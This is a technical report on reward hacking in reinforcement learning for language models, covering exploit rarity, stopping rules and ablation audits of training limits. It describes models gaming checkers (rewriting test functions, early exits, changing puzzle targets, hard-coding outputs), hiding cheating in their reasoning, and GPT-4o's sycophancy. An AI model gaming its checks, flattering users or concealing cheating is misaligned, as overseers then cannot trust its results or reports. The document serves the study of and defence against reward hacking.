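A run of 400 steps with 512 responses per step samples 204,800 responses. If each response has probability p of using an exploit, the exploit is expected to appear 204,800 · p times, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^204,800. The table compares this run with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which sampled 5.3 million responses.

| Probability of the exploit | Expected appearances in 204,800 responses | Chance of at least one | Chance in 5.3 million |
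|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 41% |

These figures assume that p stays fixed, but training on other responses can raise or lower it before the exploit first appears. They also require an estimate of p, which is hard to get for rare exploits. If an auditor samples 10,000 responses from the reference policy and finds no exploit, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the exploit would appear about 61 times in the run on average. To show that it should appear less than once on average, the auditor would need more than 600,000 samples with no exploit, three times as many as the run uses.

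EleutherAI, a research group, has been testing whether importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities with less compute. This method draws responses from a distribution that produces hacks more often, then corrects for the difference. But many different texts can carry out the same hack, and the chosen distribution may miss most of them.

A policy rarely learns an exploit from a single appearance. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. In a few puzzles that tool never works, and the player must switch to another. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could make a timely switch as rare as they liked. They then trained the models with GRPO and called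 a run successful if the model learned to switch on more than half of nine rules.

In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. The researchers therefore used the model's probabilities before training to estimate how many groups would include at least one attempt that switched and won. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

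By this count, the 1-in-10,000 exploit would take hold in between a tenth and a half of runs with 204,800 responses, although it would almost certainly appear in all of them. A one-in-a-million exploit would need about 35 million responses to have even odds of taking hold. The exact thresholds will not apply to ordinary pipelines, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the researchers were studying a behaviour they wanted. Counting groups should still make sense there, since GRPO reinforces an exploit and an honest answer equally if they earn the same reward.

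Several of their results bear on what an auditor can conclude from a clean run:

- In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned no rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 fell in between. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence about the next run of the same recipe.
- A switch that no run had learned on the original budget was learnable with more. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted.
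- Splitting a fixed budget into separate runs from the same base model made learning less likely. With one continuous run, 9 of 10 seeds succeeded, but with eight short runs, only 3 of 10 did so even once.
- Repeating problems helped more than the count predicted. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times, against about 2.5-fold on problems it had not seen.

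The comparison of short and continuous runs matters whenever a developer extends a finished run. An exploit may have grown unnoticed from one response in a million to one in ten thousand, and the extension starts from that higher rate.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied actual exploits in 325 coding runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt said that a function, run_tests(), would check the solution but did not show its code, so the model could write its own version that accepted anything. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses exploited this loophole.

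A policy that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that the course of training matters as well as flaws in the reward. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt all changed the date of onset. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the typical run seems to have ended before onset. (The simulated and real medians agree exactly there, as they would if both had reached the last step.)

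In Deng and colleagues' experiment, sampling more responses per prompt made onset earlier. They kept 16 prompts per step, so larger groups meant more responses in total. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, the model learned the switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 attempts but in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Those runs had a fixed total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer problems. With groups of 256, they covered only 400 problems, of which about 20 could reward the switch.

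Putting easy problems first also tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

They also built a simulator that tracks how often the policy solves, exploits or fails each prompt, and how success on one prompt affects the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3 percent. Five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5 percent, which shows how much onset varies between seeds. Prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders. The simulator needs a detector for the exploit and reference runs on the same pool of prompts, so it cannot predict the onset of an exploit no one has identified.

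How hard an exploit is to find also depends on the model and the prompt. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. A step budget that seems safe with one prompt may therefore allow hacking after a small change in wording.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

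If developers could calculate when further training risks lowering the true reward, they could stop the run at that point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a stopping rule for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies, the one in which expected reward rises fastest.

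The achievable frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy reward starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face, where it has stopped taking some action altogether. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward falls. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of such a fall grows as training continues.

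Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and the path now runs at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, so in the worst case it changes by cos(φ + θ) per unit of distance. This is negative when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

The inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in its theorem. In the table's example, the angle is exactly 30 degrees and the reward vectors have length 1, so the rule stops the run when the proxy gain falls below 0.5.

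| Angle of the path to the proxy | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Worst true gain | Best true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

At 70 degrees the rule stops the run because the true reward might fall, but it might also keep rising almost as fast as before. Karwowski and colleagues proved that stopping at this point prevents a fall for every true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along the path.

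They tested the rule on grid worlds, random environments and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule and in none with it. Stopping early reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the environment. The reduction was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Applying the rule requires a reliable upper limit on θ and a way to measure the distance between occupancy measures, and a language model pipeline has neither. If we treat a whole response as one action, then for a single prompt cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over all possible responses, weighting each response equally. We can't estimate this correlation directly by sampling from a model, because a model produces some responses far more often than others.

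θ can be large when a checker is flawed. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 99 times as many incorrect ones, and that both kinds are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. The correlation is then √(1/100), or 0.1, which makes θ about 84 degrees. The rule would end the run as soon as the path turned by more than about 6 degrees. If a developer assumed a smaller θ, the guarantee would no longer hold.

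Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, while gold reward peaked and declined. Stopping when the proxy reward gained per unit of √KL begins to fall would therefore have given little warning of the decline, although both quantities are easy to measure.

### Stopping in practice

Developers instead tend to rely on evaluations during the run and on caps they set after an earlier run fails. *DeepSeek-R1* reports, for example, that DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's second stage after finding that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined.

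If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps used 204,800 responses, the same number as in the worked example, and only some of them answered prompts with preference rewards. The cap therefore makes very rare exploits unlikely to appear, but common ones, such as flattery or padding, can still appear often. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 in this stage to keep the text coherent, which would have made rare responses even rarer.

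A decline in programming performance is a useful stopping signal because it doesn't depend on the helpfulness reward. Many pipelines have a less independent signal. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) held back 1,000 maths problems from training and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 responses per problem. This pass rate shows whether gains extend to new problems, but it can't reveal a flaw in the checker.

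The interval between evaluations matters too. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a run without added safeguards in which the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The table gives the true reward for that run and three others.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
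| No added safeguard | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Updates restricted to five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

All four methods reached similar peaks. The unprotected run would have finished only 0.025 below the best method if stopped at exactly the right time, but it lost everything when stopped late. Gradient regularization, which did well in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, only postponed the collapse here. The restricted updates avoided it by keeping the policy close to the direction of a clean training run, so they depend on having such a run.

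It can be hard to tell when exploitation began, even with a separate measure of true reward, because the curves are noisy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two signals, the gap between proxy and clean reward and the presence of the known shortcut in high-scoring responses. Onset is the first step at which both smoothed signals exceed their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds fixed in advance and took the most common onset step. Onset times differed substantially between the biases they had planted in the judge, so a fixed step limit that stops one exploit in time may be far too late for another.

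The checkpoint at onset is also a poor one to keep. The coding runs define onset as the point where the policy cheats in half its responses, so a developer needs to go back to an earlier checkpoint. An evaluation of 200 responses has a 13 percent chance of missing an exploit that the policy uses in 1 percent of its responses. If the odds of that exploit double every ten steps, it will appear in half of all responses about 66 steps later, before the next evaluation if evaluations are 100 steps apart.

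### A stopping signal that shared the reward's flaw

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

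The new model generally did well on standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users who had the old version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable user data more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began a full rollback three days later.

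The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better on both. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the reward. OpenAI has since said it will evaluate models for sycophancy as part of its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

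This was a decision about release, and OpenAI does not say whether ending the training run sooner would have prevented the problem. But the same difficulty arises in choosing a checkpoint. If the selection metric rewards the same fault as the proxy, a developer may pass over a sound early checkpoint for a later one that exploits the proxy.

Checking a judge model before training can also miss the fault. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a judge that is accurate on typical responses but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose the reference policy produces a bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge scores it 1 instead of −1 but correctly scores every other response 0. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.004, but the optimal policy for the judge's scores at a KL coefficient of 0.04 gives bad responses almost every time.

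To address this, they collect expert labels on responses that training might make common. They sample from a policy already optimized against the judge and favour its less likely responses. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but using labels on the original model's responses did not. Testing candidate stopping signals on similar responses would also help, since a measure that works on ordinary responses may fail on the ones a long run produces.

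### Longer runs

Cost used to keep many runs short. R1-Zero's training sampled about 20 times as many responses as InstructGPT's. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and lasted 7,400 steps, 3.5 times as long as ProRL, an earlier project known for long training.

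Long runs are no longer limited to the largest projects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for code, reports runs of 4,000 to 8,000 steps. Other runs are still short, including those in *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which trains models on long documents. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes reasoning models for Cantonese, falls between these two papers in compute used. The GPU-hours in the table come from chips of different speeds.

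| Run | Steps | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 30B | 50 | About 450 |
| *Beyond Reward Engineering*, 8B | 100 | About 800 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30B, second stage | 300 | 1,223 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B | 6,000 | About 610 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B reasoning | 8,000 | About 11,300 |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8B | 7,400 | 100,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 10,400 | 101,000 |

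The 7B code run took 6,000 steps but cost less than the 100-step run on long documents. It would cost about $1,200 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Steps vary in length, from about 20 seconds in the 32B code run to about 15 minutes in the Cantonese run, so a cheaper run does not always have fewer steps.

Reinforcement learning can also use most of a small project's budget. For the Cantonese models, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization combined. Generating responses took more than 80 percent of the time in each step. A team in that position has a strong financial reason to stop early, but that reason weakens as generation gets cheaper.

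With the same batch size and learning rate, a run ten times as long can find exploits that are ten times rarer. If KL kept growing with the square of the step count, the longer run would also end with 100 times the KL. A reward that seemed safe in a short run may therefore not be safe in a longer one.

Better forecasts give developers another reason to continue. Khatri and colleagues fitted the held-out pass rate R to the compute C with

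R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness of the rise. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the next 50,000. Developers can use such a curve to decide whether more training is worth the money, but the pass rate comes from an automatic checker, so any exploit that the checker accepts counts as progress.

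## Testing which limits bind in a given pipeline

Experiments on KL penalties, clipping and entropy bonuses disagree partly because their rewards, models and run lengths differ. A developer who wants to know what restrains a particular pipeline has to test that pipeline. The basic test removes one limit at a time and measures the effect on exploitation:

1. Choose an evaluator that training never uses.
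2. Plant a known exploit, or use an environment that already has one.
3. Run the unchanged recipe with several random seeds.
4. Remove or loosen one limit, run the recipe again, then restore that limit before moving on to the next.
5. Continue every run well past its usual end.
6. Compare true reward and exploit rate at equal steps, then again at equal proxy reward.

### The evaluator and the exploit

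The evaluator stands in for the true reward, so it must not share the weakness that the exploit uses. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a suitable pair of evaluators. The training evaluator ran each program inside pytest, a common testing tool. A program could fool it with the three tricks from the UK AI Security Institute's coding runs: an early exit, an object that equals everything it is compared with, or a file that alters the test report. The strict evaluator called the program's main function in a separate process and compared the answer with the expected one as text. This blocks all three tricks, because an early exit produces no answer, text comparison doesn't use the object's own definition of equality, and nothing loads the extra file.

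They counted a response as a confirmed cheat only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the training evaluator and failed the strict one, because a program may never run a trick that appears in its code. Deng and colleagues used a broader definition in their coding runs. A correct solution still counted as a cheat if the model had also written a test function that accepted a placeholder program, rejected the reference solution or checked less than the real tests did. This definition includes attempts to cheat that did not affect the result. Rates under the two definitions are not comparable, so an auditor should choose one before the first run.

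The strict evaluator at Meta used the same test inputs as the training evaluator, so programs with the expected outputs hard-coded still passed both. Such programs accounted for most of the tasks that the Qwen models appeared to solve. Running the programs on new inputs would have revealed the hard-coding.

Tasks without a checkable answer need a judge for evaluation, and that judge may share the training judge's blind spots. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained against one judge model and evaluated with three others from different model families. Using several judges makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but someone should still read a sample of the highest-scoring responses.

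*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to plant exploits whose use software can detect with certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this method to command-line tasks by putting files such as the solution in a directory called admin and logging every time an agent opens one. Every logged access is real, but the log misses agents that cheat in other ways, so the measured rate of cheating is a lower bound.

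### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which the true reward is exact and takes little compute. The model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It receives two Python files, one with the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both.

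The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the returned answer. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a cheat. In one example, a model failed to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

The researchers trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the game. Next they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before running GRPO. They kept every solution the checker accepted, including the 1.2 percent, or about 190, in which o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, now reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training,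 while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated when they repeated the process without the cheating examples.

Another experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Models generally began cheating sooner when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a cheating rate of about 80 percent whether the share was 5, 10 or 20 percent, so a smaller share only delayed the cheating. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and at roughly 50 percent with the larger ones.

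Two pipelines with identical limits can therefore behave very differently because of a few examples in an earlier training stage. An auditor should start from the checkpoint that the real pipeline uses, not a public model of the same size. Countdown-Code does not show which limits matter, because its published settings give neither a KL coefficient nor a clip range. Testing the limits there is practical, since no experiment took more than 60 hours on two A40 GPUs.

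It also shows the danger of searching for only one exploit. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated in 61 percent of its responses, always by changing the target. The contaminated 7B model almost always replaced the checker instead. A search only for changes to the checker would have missed all of the 3B model's cheating.

### What each comparison shows

Comparing runs with and without a limit at the same step shows whether the limit matters at the run length the developer plans to use. If, at step 300, the exploit rate is higher without the KL penalty, the penalty was restraining exploitation. The comparison does not show whether the penalty would still restrain it at step 900.

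The runs need to continue until the run with the limit either catches up with the run without it, which means the limit only delays optimization, or levels off below it, as expected if the limit is a bound. If the recipe lowers the learning rate to zero, this requires a fresh run on a longer schedule.

Checking one late checkpoint isn't enough, because exploitation can disappear and return. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model in the UK AI Security Institute's coding runs. The model learned to cheat, collapsed to almost no reward, and then, with further training, learned to cheat again, more robustly. An auditor who looked only at the collapsed model might have concluded that a limit had stopped the cheating.

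Comparing runs at equal proxy reward shows whether a limit targets exploitation or slows all learning. With a pass/fail checker, the proxy reward is the share of tasks passed, whether honestly or by cheating. Suppose that at step 200 a penalized run passes 40 percent of tasks, including 4 points from cheating, while an unpenalized run passes 70 percent, including 20 points from cheating. Slower learning alone could explain the 16-point difference in cheating. If the unpenalized run also had 4 points of cheating when it first reached 40 percent, the penalty only slowed learning, whereas 12 points would mean the penalty reduced the share of passes that came from cheating. The comparison should use the first time each run reaches a given proxy reward, because cheats can keep replacing honest solutions after the proxy reward levels off.

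It is also useful to train a control with the exploit closed and otherwise identical settings, as Golechha and colleagues did. The control shows how much a policy can learn without the exploit, which matters because a policy that learns nothing also has a low exploit rate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which retested a method for preventing reward hacking, raises this problem about its own results. Its agents didn't exploit the reward, but they trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and may have been too weak to find the exploit. For a similar reason, Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating on ordinary coding problems as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Reporting both this share and cheating as a share of all responses keeps readers from mistaking a weak model for an honest one.

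### How many responses and how many seeds

Grading too few responses can hide a real difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between exploit rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm (each version of the recipe) needs about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

graded responses. For 5 percent against 10 percent, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. The formula assumes independent responses. Ten responses to each of 43 prompts provide much less information, because some prompts invite the exploit more than others. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, those 430 are worth only about 116 independent ones.

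Grading 430 independent responses gives a precise exploit rate for only one trained model. Another seed may produce a very different model, as it did in the multiplication and text-puzzle experiments. Suppose exploit rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Grading 430 responses adds a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the total uncertainty for one run is 10.1 points. Grading ten times as many responses reduces it only to 10.0, while averaging over five seeds with 430 responses each reduces it to 4.5.

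With that much variation, about five seeds per arm are enough to detect a 20-point difference, but detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 60. An auditor on an ordinary budget should therefore look for large effects, including on timing. In Deng and colleagues' tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, the median onset from five runs differed from the median of five others by between 9 and 45 percent, excluding one recipe whose runs usually ended before onset. A limit that seems to delay exploitation by a fifth may therefore have no effect.

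### Signals to log during training

Logging a few internal measurements helps to explain why an arm behaved as it did.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference policy | How far the policy has drifted, and whether a penalty is holding it | Exploits that add little KL |
| Clip fraction | Whether the clip acts at all | How much the clipped tokens matter |
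| Entropy | Loss of variety, or reinforcement of unusual text | Whether the common responses are honest |
| Gap between proxy and true reward | Exploitation that the evaluator can recognize | Flaws that the evaluator shares |
| Gradient norm (length of the gradient) | A sudden change in how training raises the reward | Exploits on a flat part of the reward |
| Change in update direction | A shift in what training is teaching | Unknown, with little testing so far |

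The gap between proxy and true reward is the most direct signal of exploitation, but honest mistakes can also widen it. EleutherAI gave each coding problem an exploitable checker and a secure one, and logged the difference between their rewards. In one run, much of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker's limited tests missed. Auditors therefore need to read responses before attributing a growing gap to exploitation.

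Gradient norm rose as exploitation began in one of the judge experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, but it also rises during fast legitimate learning.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes a signal based on the weights. For each weight matrix, the method finds the single output direction that accounts for most of the total change since training began. It then measures the similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. In a clean run of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers. In a run where the model exploited a loophole in the prompt, it was about 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1.

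Two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.02, so the exploiting run still moved in broadly the same direction in most layers. Without safeguards, the proxy reward had levelled off by step 50. A comparison with step 80 can therefore help confirm exploitation, but no one has shown that it gives early warning. The evidence comes from a preliminary study of one model. Removing a limit might itself change the update direction, so an auditor should compare each arm with an exploit-free control on the same settings.

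Prime Intellect found that another measurement, the variance of the exploit's reward among responses to the same prompt, peaked within two steps of when the exploit began to spread rapidly. This peak is of limited use because the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent. The peak therefore arrives when about half the responses already contain the exploit.

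The model's written reasoning is a poor signal to log. In Meta's experiment, models that had learned about the exploits from documents hid or disguised them in their reasoning. This happened in about 30 percent of confirmed cases of cheating by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma.

### A worked audit with invented figures

Suppose a developer trains a coding model for 300 steps with a pass/fail reward, from which a KL penalty with β = 0.02 is subtracted. The developer uses a clip range of 0.2, four updates per batch and a constant learning rate. An auditor plants a weakness in the test software and finds that the reference policy exploits it in 3 of 10,000 responses. The auditor then trains three versions of the recipe for 900 steps, with five seeds each, and grades 430 responses at every checkpoint. **All the results below are invented.** They are averages over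 seeds, with ranges in brackets.

| | Unchanged | No clip | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate at step 300 | 4% (2–9%) | 5% (2–11%) | 38% (21–55%) |
| Step at which proxy reward first reaches 60% | 310 | 300 | 170 |
| Exploit rate at that step | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Median step at which half the responses exploit | 620 | 600 | 330 |
| Exploit rate at step 900 | 91% | 92% | 96% |

Removing the clip changes every figure by less than the variation between seeds, so the clip doesn't seem to matter for this exploit. The auditor should still check the clip fraction, because the clip might matter at a higher learning rate.

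Removing the KL penalty has a large effect at step 300, but the unchanged recipe also reaches a 91 percent exploit rate by step 900, so the penalty only delays exploitation. At equal proxy reward, the exploit rates are almost the same with and without it. The penalty slowed legitimate learning about as much as it slowed exploitation, and the developer could have achieved much the same result by dropping it and stopping near step 170. Stopping at step 300 keeps the finished model's exploit rate at 4 percent, and the model loses that protection if the developer later extends the run because scores are still rising.

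The break-even formula is consistent with this reading. On a problem with no competing honest solutions, an exploit with a starting probability of 3 in 10,000 takes over at any β below 0.12, which is six times the recipe's value. Holding the exploit to 1 percent would require a β of about 0.28. Another arm at that value could test whether the penalty can act as a bound, but the penalty would also limit honest learning. A problem that the reference policy solves honestly once in 100 attempts would end up solved only about a quarter of the time at that β.

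An audit like this is affordable when the model is small. Deng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs used about a quarter of a GPU-hour per step on A100s. At that rate, 15 runs of 900 steps would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, or $6,900 at $2 an hour.

### How the test can mislead

Removing limits one at a time can miss redundant limits. Suppose a KL penalty and a low learning rate can each keep an exploit below 5 percent throughout a run without the other. Removing just one leaves the exploit below 5 percent, so neither limit appears to matter, but removing both lets the exploit spread. An arm with every limit removed would reveal this. With three limits, the auditor can also run the three arms that keep only one limit, for a total of eight arms covering every combination.

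Settings that aren't usually considered limits, such as the choice of optimizer, can matter as much. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the small average rise in the shared wrong answer came from their main training method, which uses exact gradients and the Adam optimizer. With sampled GRPO, that answer's share of accepted answers rose by 66 percentage points. With plain gradient descent, it reached 100 percent and true accuracy fell to zero. An auditor who changes the optimizer or the training software while removing a limit can't tell which change caused the result.

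A planted exploit is often easier to find than a natural one. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives the model permission to edit its own evaluator, and acknowledges that production systems are not typically set up this way. A limit that doesn't stop the model from finding such an exploit might still keep it from finding a rarer one for a whole run.

Planting exploits of different rarity helps with this problem. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, and chose a different word for each run.

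| Rewarded word | Share of stories using it before training | Steps until half used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit but never makes it safe. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The starting shares all match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once before training. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent. The experiment also didn't test exploits as rare as one in a million.

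The difficulty of the honest task also affects how soon an exploit takes over. In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a list of writing rules. The word took over after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the main reward, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps when it could improve gradually on seven rules. An auditor who plants an exploit only in very hard tasks will therefore tend to underestimate the limits' effect on ordinary tasks.

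Results from small models transfer best within a family. Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to the smaller Qwen3 model, ranked recipes for the larger one by onset with a correlation of 0.85. Ranking them from five real runs of each recipe on the larger model gave a correlation of only 0.67. Transfer may not work across families. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 percent of the test problems, while the larger Qwen3 32B exploited fewer than 5 percent. An audit on a small Qwen model could therefore greatly overstate how safe a set of limits would be for a GPT-OSS model.
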